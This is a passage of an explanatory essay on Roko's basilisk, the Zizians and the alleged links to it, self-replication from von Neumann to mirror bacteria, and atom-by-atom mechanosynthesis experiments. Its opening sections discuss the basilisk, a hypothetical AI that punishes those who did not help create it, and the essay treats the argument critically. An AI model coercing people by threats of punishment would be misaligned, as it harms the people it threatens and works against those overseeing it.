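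In the survey, respondents who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have given money to Yudkowsky's institute, but they gave only about 5% of the total donated, roughly their share of the respondents. They are also likely to worry about AI for other reasons, so their donations are weak evidence that fear of punishment motivated them.

### Did suppression spread the idea?

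Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. One is knowing too much, as when a witness to a crime is in danger because of what she saw. The danger Roko described is of this kind, and it exists only if his argument works. Information can also distress people directly, and Roko's post could do that even if his argument was wrong, just as a false rumour of a bomb can cause a panic.

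The deletion of Roko's post fits Bostrom's category of attention hazards. Someone looking for a dangerous idea must search through thousands of harmless ones, and a prominent ban shows her where to look. Bostrom warned that the best response to a hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist.

Many people think this is what went wrong at LessWrong, and call it the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something makes it famous. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The name "Roko's basilisk" began trending on Google only in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion. Most of the press coverage came later still, and much of it was about the ban. Without the ban, reporters would have had a much less interesting story, about a philosophical argument that a blog's readers had rejected in the comments.

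One commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* pointed out that famous cases of censorship are misleading, because nearly all of them are failures and nobody hears about censorship that works. Reddit moderators quietly remove comments all the time, and the people who wrote them often don't notice. This suggests that publicity about the ban did more damage than the deletion. The ban probably helped spread the idea, but there is no way to find out how far it would have travelled otherwise.

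The idea also spread as a joke. The musician Grimes named a character in a 2015 music video "Rococo Basilisk", a pun on Roko's name and the ornate eighteenth-century style. According to The Conversation, Elon Musk later thought of the same pun, found that Grimes had already used it and wrote to her, and the two became a couple.

### Religion and distress

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the affair as "implicit religion", a term for secular beliefs and activities that resemble religious ones. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, she considers what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments, and how people come to expect the Singularity to be a being with its own purposes. She finds this significant because the community openly opposed religion and aimed to perfect human rationality. Her comparison helps explain why the idea attracted attention and why retellings so often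 turned it into a demand for obedience. It does not settle whether the argument is sound, since both sound and unsound arguments can resemble religious ones.

Reports of serious distress are few and mostly second-hand. One is Roko's remark about the nightmares. In another, a later LessWrong commenter recalled that the basilisk had very badly upset someone prone to anxiety and obsession. This may well have been the person who had the nightmares.

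The 2016 survey gives a better idea of how common such worry was among people who knew the community. About 21% of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, but this includes people who felt only a moment's unease, and more than half of the 21% added that they worried about everything. Asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 93 of 1,518 people chose a day or more, including 13 who chose a month or more. Respondents who reported an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely to have worried. Long-lasting fear of the basilisk therefore seems to be rare but real, although a volunteer survey cannot show whether the idea caused an illness or became the focus of an existing one.

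### The Zizians

Much graver claims concern a group of young computer scientists whom outsiders call the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom the authorities describe as their apparent leader. Police and prosecutors have linked the group to six deaths. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* set out the state of the cases in February 2026:

| Deaths | Legal position in February 2026 |
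|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind in California, 2022 | Two members awaiting trial over the attack |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, parents of a member, in Pennsylvania, 2022 | No charges; their daughter denies any role |
| Curtis Lind, in California, January 2025 | One member awaiting trial for murder |
| The border agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member, in a shootout in Vermont, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut awaiting trial for murder after pleading not guilty |

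None of the criminal cases had reached trial by then. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty against Youngblut, according to WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026). Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reported that her lawyer complained in July that he had received only limited evidence after 18 months. LaSota faced weapons, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland, and a separate federal charge of being an armed fugitive. In November 2026, Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* reported that she would represent herself in the federal gun case.

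The evidence connecting any of this with the basilisk is much weaker than some headlines suggest. Al-Sibai's *Police Arrest Alleged Leader of “Roko’s Basilisk” Cult Linked to Multiple Murders* puts the idea at the centre of the story, but gets LaSota's surname wrong. An Associated Press report carried by PBS, *Leader of Zizians cultlike group linked to 6 killings ordered held*, draws on interviews, court records and the group's online writing. It describes the group's goals as unclear and lists radical veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence among the group's subjects. The agency's case-by-case account in The Independent does not mention the basilisk.

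Some evidence suggests that LaSota took an interest in the basilisk. Futurism's *Dark Beginnings* describes LaSota as obsessed with it. The article retells a newspaper interview with Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, who used to go for long walks with LaSota to discuss the dangers of AI. *The Zizians*, by the pseudonymous critic Mojave, lists the basilisk as part of the group's philosophy, along with functional decision theory and a theory about the two halves of the brain. Longreads' *The Delirious Violent Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), which recommends a long *Wired* investigation, also names the basilisk among the ideas in the story.

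These accounts describe what LaSota and her associates thought about, but they do not establish why anyone died. People can be fascinated by an idea without acting on it, and the group held many other unusual beliefs. Lind was due to testify against members of the group when he died, so a court could convict someone of killing him without considering AI. Beam (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Rationalists, as members of the community around LessWrong often call themselves, were asking whether their ideas had played a part. The question is reasonable, but the claim that the basilisk led to the killings is an allegation that no court is known to have upheld.

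### A criticism of the AI industry

By 2026, writers were using the basilisk to criticise the people who build AI. HeadTopics' *Basilisco de Roku*, a Spanish-language article, presents it as evidence of the extreme beliefs of the industry's leaders and lists several of their philosophies, including accelerationism and the hope of defeating death. The article does not show that any of these leaders fears the basilisk. An undated blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, calls the basilisk a belief and uses it to discredit *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Since Yudkowsky rejected Roko's argument, its appearance on his website is a poor reason to dismiss the book.

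Albert Burneko's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 2026) responds to two Anthropic engineers who had written on Twitter that AI could kill everyone, one of whom put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Burneko thinks most people in the industry who issue such warnings want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue only about how to build it. He sees the same trick in the basilisk argument, in which people are supposed to treat a possible future as fixed and obey it in advance.

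Burneko uses the popular version of the basilisk, which reverses Roko's conclusion. The engineers' warning also differs from the basilisk, because an AI that killed everyone would not spare the people who had helped it. Burneko acknowledges that one of the two engineers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic. That resignation is hard to reconcile with a wish to make AI seem inevitable.

But Burneko is right about a weakness in the popular version. The basilisk can punish people only if enough of them help to build it, and each person who gives in because others might do so makes the threat a little more real. If they could agree to refuse, there would be no AI to punish them.

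## What is known about things that copy themselves

Unlike the basilisk, which needs people to help build it, grey goo would need no help after the first machine, because each machine would build more. The first step in the grey goo scenario, self-copying from raw materials, breaks no law of nature, because bacteria already do it.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. The difficulty is that the new machine needs instructions too. If the instructions had to describe everything in the finished machine, they would have to include a description of themselves, which would have to include another description, without end.

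Von Neumann's solution appears in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks completed after his death. The machine has four parts, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* labels as follows. A constructor, A, builds whatever a description specifies. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions. A controller, C, switches the other two on in turn. The last part is a description of the other three, f(A + B + C). The machine copies itself in three steps:

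1. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second f(A + B + C).
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the original description and builds a new A, B and C.
3. The constructor attaches the second description to the new machine.

The description doesn't have to include a description of itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Similarly, a photocopier can copy a page in any language. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, calls this double use of the instructions, which are both followed and copied, the fundamental aspect of the design.

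If the description also covers an extra device, the new machine has that device and the instructions for making more of them. Changes to the description therefore pass to later generations, which makes evolution possible. According to Indiana University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann was looking for the logic of machines that could evolve, and he knew there were simpler ways to self-replicate. His constructor could build any machine from a given stock of parts, but a grey goo machine would only have to build itself.

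Biologists later found that cells work in much the same way:

| Part | What it does | Counterpart in a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor | builds what the description specifies | ribosomes and the molecules that assist them |
| Copier | duplicates the description | DNA polymerase enzymes |
| Controller | decides what happens when | molecules that switch genes on and off |
| Description | stores the instructions | DNA |

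A ribosome makes a protein by reading a working copy of a gene and joining amino acids in the order the gene specifies. Some of these proteins become parts of new ribosomes. DNA polymerase copies the whole DNA molecule, regardless of what its genes do. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger suggested in 1944 that chromosomes were both the plan and the builder. The biologist Sydney Brenner said in an interview for Web of Stories that Schrödinger was wrong about this and von Neumann was right.

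The match is not exact, because cells contain many complications that von Neumann left out. But dividing bacteria show that something microscopic can build a copy of itself from a stored description.

### Closure

Von Neumann assumed that his machine could take finished parts from a stockroom. Outside a laboratory, a replicator must find or make everything it needs. A replicator has closure if it can get every material, part and instruction, and enough energy, from its surroundings.

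A machine that makes nearly all of its own parts can still be far from copying itself unaided. Some hobbyists' 3D printers can print many of the plastic parts for another printer, but a person has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble everything. Suppose a better machine could make 99% of its parts and needed only one outside computer chip for each copy. A stock of 1,000 chips would allow at most 1,000 new machines, however fast each one worked.

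Viruses have the same problem. They carry a description but no ribosomes, so they can copy themselves only inside a cell. Some cells also depend heavily on others. In 2025, researchers described the genome of a microbe they named *Sukunaarchaeum*, which has only 189 genes for proteins. Most of these are for copying and reading its DNA, and it seems to rely on a host for almost everything else.

Other cells can copy themselves from simple raw materials. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can grow in water containing a simple sugar and a few mineral salts. *Prochlorococcus*, an ocean bacterium less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, uses sunlight to build itself from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. Making every part from raw materials has therefore been demonstrated at the size that grey goo requires, but only in living cells.

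A machine that lived in the open would need more than von Neumann's four parts. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American group, listed five capabilities that grey goo would have to fit into one small package, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes:

- mobility, to travel through the environment
- a shell, to keep out ultraviolet light and unwanted chemicals
- control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and a computer to interpret them
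- metabolism, to break down whatever chemicals it finds into simple ingredients
- fabrication, to turn those ingredients into machinery

Von Neumann's scheme covers only control and fabrication. A tiny fabricator in a factory could do without the other three because the factory would supply what it needs, but it would stop working outside.

### The heat that copying must release

Anything that copies itself must also obey the second law of thermodynamics. Total entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, cannot fall, so making an orderly copy must increase entropy elsewhere. A dividing bacterium makes an orderly new cell out of disorderly food, but it also releases heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings by more than enough to compensate.

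England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, calculated the least heat that something must release when it copies itself. His method compares how often a process happens with how often it would happen in reverse. The rarer the reverse is by comparison, the more entropy the process must produce. Bacteria regularly divide, for example, but nobody has seen a new bacterium turn back into the food and oxygen that went into it.

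Suppose that each replicator makes copies at a rate *g*, and that each new copy turns back into its exact ingredients at a rate *δ*. Let *q* be the average heat released per copy, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Let *Δs* be the change in entropy inside the system, including the food, measured in units of *k*. Then

*q* / *kT* + *Δs* ≥ ln(*g* / *δ*).

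Making one copy produces total entropy of at least the natural logarithm of the ratio between the copying rate and the reversal rate. A less durable replicator can therefore produce less entropy per copy. But logarithms grow slowly, so making the ratio a million times larger adds only ln(1,000,000), or about 14, to the minimum.

England's simplest example is a molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Researchers had made it copy itself in about an hour. Each copy requires one new chemical link, and these links last about four years in water. He calculated that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and measurements suggest that it releases about 10. The same reaction in DNA, where links last tens of millions of years, would have to release at least 16, so it could not run at that speed. Cells copy DNA much faster, but they use enzymes and extra energy.

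For *E. coli*, England had to estimate the chance of a reversal that will almost certainly never happen. He reasoned that it must be less likely than all 1.6 billion of the cell's peptide bonds, the links in its proteins, breaking by chance. Since a single bond lasts about 600 years and the cell divides every 20 minutes, he calculated that each division must release at least about 42 *kT* of heat per bond. Real *E. coli* release about 220 *kT* per bond, less than six times the minimum. That adds up to about 1.5 billionths of a joule per division.

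The "six" is a rough figure. England's preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), gave a figure of less than three, which rose because he changed his model of how the cell would fall apart.

The physics behind the calculation is sound. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's general relation in another way and thought it a serious basis for discussing biology. But Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the relation does not limit how fast real replicators multiply and die. Dead bacteria decay into other things by processes unrelated to copying in reverse, and do not turn back into sugar and oxygen.

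About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die in each generation. If *δ* is this death rate, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy for the whole cell. This limit is true but far too low to matter, because the real figure is about 50 billion times larger. Breaking down a single molecule of ATP, which cells use to carry energy, produces about 20 units.

Kolchinsky also found a problem with the formula when *δ* means exact reversal. For a population of *n* replicators, the same reasoning gives a minimum entropy production of ln(*g* / *δ*) + ln *n* per copy. This minimum grows without limit as the population grows, but the entropy produced in building each replicator does not. So *g* and *δ* cannot both be fixed rates per replicator, although the formula assumes they are.

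Kolchinsky's objection is convincing, but neither version of the physics rules out grey goo. England thought that *E. coli* might grow much faster while releasing the same amount of heat, and that the speed of its chemical reactions was probably a much tighter limit. MIT News suggested that faster bacteria could be useful in synthetic biology. Physicists have derived the result that copying must produce entropy, but no known law of thermodynamics prevents a replicator from being faster than bacteria. This doesn't settle whether anybody could build one.

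### Copies made in the laboratory

Researchers have made several artificial replicators, and the simplest are single molecules. Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce described the RNA in England's example in 2009. It comes in two types, and each makes the other by joining two prepared halves. Copying could continue indefinitely as long as someone kept moving a sample into a fresh supply of halves. Joining two halves is a much simpler task than building the whole molecule from small pieces.

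In February 2026, researchers at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge reported progress towards that harder task. They had found an RNA molecule only 45 units long that can copy other RNA. In separate experiments, it made its complementary strand, which can serve as a template for new copies, and a copy of itself. The researchers had to supply ready-made pieces three units long and keep the mixture in ice. After 72 days, the yield was about 0.2%. They had not joined the two steps into a continuing cycle, so no further generations followed.

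Larger structures can also be copied. DNA origami folds a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape. In 2017, a group at New York University used it to make flat rafts that joined in pairs. Loose rafts stuck to a joined pair, ultraviolet light bonded the new rafts to each other, and warming released them as a second pair. The group produced more than 7 million copies in 24 cycles; perfect doubling would have produced about 16.8 million. But the researchers had made every raft beforehand and controlled the light and heat for each cycle. The pairs copied only the pattern in which the rafts were joined.

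In 2025, researchers at Harvard made tiny bubbles without any biological machinery. Under green light, simple chemicals in water reacted to form molecules that gathered into bubbles. These released material that formed new generations of bubbles for as long as the chemicals and the light lasted. The bubbles contain no description of themselves, so they cannot pass on the design of a complicated machine.

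The best-known artificial case is probably the xenobots, clusters of living frog cells about half a millimetre across. In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Joshua Bongard and colleagues put xenobots in a dish with thousands of loose frog cells. The swimming xenobots pushed the loose cells into piles, and the larger piles grew into new xenobots that could do the same. Spherical xenobots produced two generations at most. The team then used a computer search to find a better shape, and the resulting C-shaped xenobots kept the process going for about four generations.

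The xenobots that headlines described as reproducing did not make any cells. The researchers took the loose cells from frog embryos, and those cells already contained everything they needed to live, stick together and grow the tiny hairs that xenobots use to swim. The C-shaped parents had round offspring, so the improvement in shape was not inherited either.

The strongest artificial example is a bacterium with a minimal genome. In 2016, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute designed a genome with only 473 genes, fewer than in any other organism known to grow on its own in a laboratory. They made its DNA chemically and put it into an existing bacterium, which began using the new genome. Its descendants copy themselves, and another group later grew a close relative of the minimal cell for 2,000 generations. After 20 doublings, an average descendant would contain less than a millionth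 of the original cell's material.

Even so, the first cell needed working ribosomes and a membrane from a natural bacterium, and its descendants need a broth rich in nutrients they cannot make. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used an AI model to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes worked, but only inside *E. coli*, which supplied everything except the genome itself.

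Every one of these replicators therefore relied on prepared parts or on machinery from living cells. They show that people can write new genetic instructions for existing cells, and that simple structures can copy themselves when people supply the parts. Nobody has yet made a self-sustaining cell from nonliving parts, or built any other machine that copies itself from raw materials. Living cells show that self-replication, the first step in the grey goo scenario, is possible. Whether the kind of machine Drexler had in mind could also copy itself remains an open question, and the answer depends partly on whether anybody can build such machines atom by atom.

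### Mirror bacteria

The closest counterpart to grey goo that many biologists treat as a serious risk is a mirror bacterium. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Mirror-image chemistry works almost identically, so a complete mirror bacterium with suitable food should be able to grow and divide as well as an ordinary one. It would be dangerous because other living things have never had to defend themselves against anything like it. Unlike grey goo, it would not need a new kind of machinery or turn forests to dust.

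*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explained the danger in *Science*. The 38 researchers who wrote it included immunologists, ecologists and some who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

Their argument begins with the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. Many of the body's defences might fail to recognise a mirror molecule, much as a left-handed glove does not fit a right hand. In experiments, mirror proteins were hard to cut into the fragments that immune cells examine, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might enter the same way and then multiply unchecked.

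Mirror bacteria might also have few natural enemies outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many predators might not be able to digest them, and most antibiotics that other microbes produce might not work on them. Animals could spread them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought that drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but that nobody could use them widely enough to stop the spread.

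Scientists could try to make mirror bacteria that depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues considered this unsafe, because the bacteria might evolve, laboratories have accidents, and somebody could remove the safeguard on purpose. They concluded that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought the ability to make it was probably at least ten years away.

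One reasonable objection is that all the evidence comes from separate molecules and ordinary bacteria, since there are no mirror bacteria to test. Another is that some of the body's defences, such as stomach acid and the bleach-like chemicals that white blood cells release, have no handedness and would damage a mirror cell as much as any other. But white blood cells have to detect an invader before they attack it, and nobody knows how well they would detect a mirror cell.

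Mirror bacteria might also struggle to find food, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues agree that this would be a disadvantage, but they think having few enemies could outweigh it in some environments. A slow-growing microbe can still spread if almost nothing kills it. This is plausible, but only for some places and hosts. An estimate would be most useful for this part of the argument, but it is also hardest to make here.

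Another worry is that alarm about a distant possibility will hold back useful research. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which could make them good medicines. CSPO, a science policy research centre, held a meeting that included a session on alternative perspectives on mirror life, and asked how regulation could keep up without overhyping the risks or stifling beneficial work. Adamala and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by recommending no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules.

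Supporters of the warning sometimes rely on how widely scientists agree with it. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees, but Glass was one of the 38 and so is not an independent source. According to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, David Relman, another member of the group, said that they had hoped to find a fatal flaw in their reasoning and could not. Their failure to find one does not show that the danger is likely, but it is better evidence than such failures usually are, because some members would have been glad to find a flaw.

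The claim that a mirror bacterium could cause an ordinary-sized catastrophe is therefore unsettled, as is the much larger claim about whole ecosystems. Both rest on far more biological detail than any account of grey goo provides about engineering.

In June 2025, more than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris for the first conference on mirror life. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. An article in Think Global Health argued that governments needed to turn scientists' self-restraint into lasting policy. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before anyone could make a mirror organism. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide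 moratorium.

None of these recommendations is legally binding. Mirror biology is still at an early stage (CNRS Le journal, *Alerte à la biologie miroir*), so there is time to agree on rules. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, June 2026) reported that some scientists were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research. A month later, Ireland wrote that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might expect.

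Adamala and colleagues also recommended research into detection, in case prevention failed. Nield reported a possible detection method in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026). Early detection would be important because people might be able to contain a small outbreak but could not treat every forest and ocean.

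## Whether machines can be built atom by atom

A mirror bacterium would use the same kind of machinery as any other cell, but Drexler's replicators would need machinery that nobody has built, with tiny arms that carry out mechanosynthesis. He made the technical case for this machinery in *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book that grew out of his doctoral thesis.

### Drexler's calculations

*Nanosystems* describes a jointed arm about 100 nanometres long, made of roughly four million atoms and working in a vacuum. The arm carries a small fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms, with its reactive end pointing outwards. It presses that end against a chosen spot, where a bond forms, and then pulls away. If the new bond holds and the fragment's bond to the arm breaks, the fragment stays behind. Drexler estimated that an arm could do this about a million times a second.

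Heat makes everything at this scale shake, so the arm has to be stiff to hit its target. It behaves like a spring, and the typical size of its wobble is

*σ* = √(*kT* / *K*),

where *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *K* is the stiffness, or the force needed to bend the arm by a given distance. Drexler calculated a stiffness of about 25 newtons per metre. At room temperature, *σ* is then about 0.013 nanometres, one-twelfth of the distance between bonded carbon atoms in diamond.

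On one common face of diamond, neighbouring sites are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so a tip that strays by more than 0.125 nanometres ends up nearer to the wrong site. That distance is almost ten times *σ*, and under the formula for random wobble, the probability of straying that far is below one in 10²¹. An arm one-fifth as stiff would stray that far about once in 70,000 attempts. Drexler therefore wanted very stiff materials like diamond rather than floppy ones like protein.

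Even with perfect aim, the wrong bond may form or break. If a wrong outcome needs more energy than the right one, the chance that heat supplies the difference falls exponentially as the difference grows. It reaches one in 10¹⁵, an error rate Drexler thought attainable, when the difference is about 35 *kT*, or 0.9 electronvolts at room temperature. Breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so there is room for a 0.9-electronvolt difference.

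These derived results depend on real tools having the stiffness and energy differences that Drexler assumed. He could not check those assumptions in 1992 because he had no real tools to measure.

### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic of the idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that an assembler could not work for two reasons. First, a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms near the new bond, so he thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. Second, the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off. Smalley concluded that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler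 co-founded to promote nanotechnology, quotes the remark in its account of the dispute.

Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which the Foresight Institute also published. He wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, "neither have nor need" such fingers. In his design, one tool holds a whole fragment, and the solid on each side of the reaction keeps the other atoms in place. This answers the fat-fingers objection, at least as Smalley described it.

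The sticky fingers objection is harder to dismiss. A tool releases an atom only if its own bond to the atom breaks before the atom's bond to the surface does, and general arguments can't settle that for every tool. Freitas and his longtime collaborator Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, worked on an early simulation of a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In four runs out of five, the version with germanium atoms at its tip pulled the pair back off. In a later, more detailed simulation, the same tool succeeded every time. Only an experiment could show which simulation was closer to the truth.

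By the end of 2003 the debate had turned to whether controlled chemical synthesis needs water. In an exchange in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News, Smalley pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and argued that machines like them could not make materials such as silicon or steel. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler replied in June 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that such synthesis needs water. Drexler had the stronger case on this point, because manufacturers were already growing diamond films from hot gas without liquid water, although they controlled the conditions and not the individual atoms.

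*Drexler Smalley Debate*, a copy of the two men's exchange in C&EN, says Smalley also worried that speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for the field. It mentions Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of runaway machines. Smalley's worry gave him a motive to call assemblers impossible, and Drexler had a motive to defend them, but neither motive affects whether assemblers are chemically possible.

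### Shaking, sticking and water

The physicist Richard Jones raised more general objections in *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World. He thought people who draw tiny submarines with propellers and gears forget how different physics is at that size.

Water molecules would constantly hit a machine in water and push it around at random, an effect called Brownian motion. An unpowered sphere one micrometre across, about the size of a bacterium, drifts by roughly its own width every second. At this scale, the water's viscosity also overwhelms momentum. A ship keeps gliding after its engines stop, but a swimmer this small stops almost as soon as it stops paddling. Surfaces also attract each other strongly at short range, so Jones expected a tiny submarine to stick to the first thing it touched. Its own moving parts might seize up for the same reason.

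Living cells use the jostling and sticking to help their soft parts assemble themselves. Jones argued that engineers should copy this method. He did not think Drexler's rigid machines contradict any physical law, but he considered them the approach least likely to produce results.

Drexler's arm would work in a sealed vacuum, so water would not slow it down or jostle it. The arm would still shake with its own heat, but the stiffness calculation already allows for that. There is also some evidence that the parts need not stick together. Experiments with graphite flakes have shown that two very flat crystals can slide over each other with almost no friction when their rows of atoms don't line up, but nobody has shown that a whole gearbox of such parts would run.

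Jones's objections apply more strongly to grey goo than to a factory, which can keep its machinery dry, clean and cold. A replicator in a pond would have to keep its interior dry while taking in food through its shell, and its exterior would be exposed to everything Jones described.

The US Congress requested an official opinion from the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, and the council gave it in its 2006 report *A Matter of Size*. The council accepted that people could calculate what atom-by-atom manufacturing systems might do, but found that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that real systems would eventually reach. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments to connect the theory with reality. This was sensible, because nobody had measured the quantities the two sides were arguing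 about.

### Moving single atoms

Experimenters had been moving atoms for years by then, mostly with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap, a process called tunnelling, and the current falls roughly tenfold for every extra tenth of a nanometre. A computer raises and lowers the needle to keep the current steady, and the needle's movements trace the bumps made by single atoms.

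In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used such a needle to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface until they spelled the company's name. Only weak attractions held the xenon in place, so this was closer to arranging atoms than building with them. Other groups soon learned to break covalent bonds by using electrons from the needle to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon. If they then let in a suitable gas, its molecules reacted only at the bare spots. Researchers have used this method to make transistors that depend on a single phosphorus atom. However, the gas molecules arrive pointing in random directions, which limits what the method can build.

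In 2003, a Japanese team came closer to mechanosynthesis by breaking and forming covalent bonds with force alone. They pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses a surface through force rather than electric current, against a silicon crystal. The tip pulled out a single silicon atom, and the team later put one back into the gap.

Diamond proved much harder. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who had publicly criticised Drexler's ideas, agreed to test some of Freitas and Merkle's proposals at the University of Nottingham. He gave up on diamond after about ten months because its surface is so difficult to image that he could not have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. He switched to silicon, and the next important experiments also used silicon.

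### A microscope turned upside down

Those experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. It began with a weakness of the ordinary microscope. Nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of its metal needle are arranged, and every accidental bump rearranges them, so chemists cannot plan a reaction in which the tip is an ingredient.

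Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoided this by swapping the two sides. They replaced the needle with a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall, which they heated to 1,200 °C until its top became a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide. They scattered tall, identical molecules over the silicon surface below. As the pyramid passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the needle, and the resulting image shows the pyramid's flat top. Building takes place on that flat top, and each molecule is also a tool that can react with it. After using one molecule, the operator moves the pyramid to the next.

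They tested the method by covering the flat top with hydrogen and using a tool to pull off one chosen atom. This worked in 27 of 28 trials. They had first turned the voltage down to zero so that no current could drive the reaction.

According to the calculations, moving the tool closer is enough to transfer the hydrogen atom. When the tool is too far away, the atom must cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to reach it. The experiment ran at about 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero, where heat would almost never supply that much energy. As the tool comes closer, the barrier shrinks to zero. The atom then moves across and ends up about 2 electronvolts lower in energy, so it does not go back.

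### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

Building requires adding atoms as well as removing them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported adding them in May 2026, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. The body of their tool is a cage shaped like adamantane, the smallest diamondoid, with a germanium atom in place of one of the carbons. Three legs attach it to the silicon surface. The germanium holds two carbon atoms, capped by an iodine atom that keeps them from reacting too early. They worked at 4 kelvin in an ultra-high vacuum, which keeps stray gas molecules away from the building site.

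To place one pair of carbon atoms, the team goes through these steps:

1. Pulses of voltage knock two neighbouring hydrogen atoms off the flat top of the pyramid, leaving two silicon atoms with nothing bonded to them.
2. Well away from that spot, a higher voltage removes the tool's iodine cap.
3. The operator lines up the tool with the middle of the bare spot and sets the voltage to zero.
4. The pyramid moves towards the tool and back again, going 50 picometres closer each time. A picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre, so each increase is about a third of the length of a bond in diamond. After every attempt the team takes an image to see whether anything has changed.
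5. Once a carbon atom has bonded to the silicon, pulling back stretches the whole chain until the bond to the germanium snaps. The carbon pair then tips over and bonds to the other bare silicon atom.
6. The pyramid moves to an unused tool, which takes a picture of the result.

Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem could have made the transfer fail when the tool pulled back. The calculated strengths of the two competing bonds were almost equal, at 5.200 electronvolts for germanium to carbon and 5.139 for silicon to carbon, so they were little help in predicting whether the carbon would stay on the tool. If anything, the slightly stronger germanium bond favored the tool keeping its carbon, but in practice the tool usually released it.

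The team also put a second pair beside the first, then used more tools to extend each pair into a chain of four carbon atoms.

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthen the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

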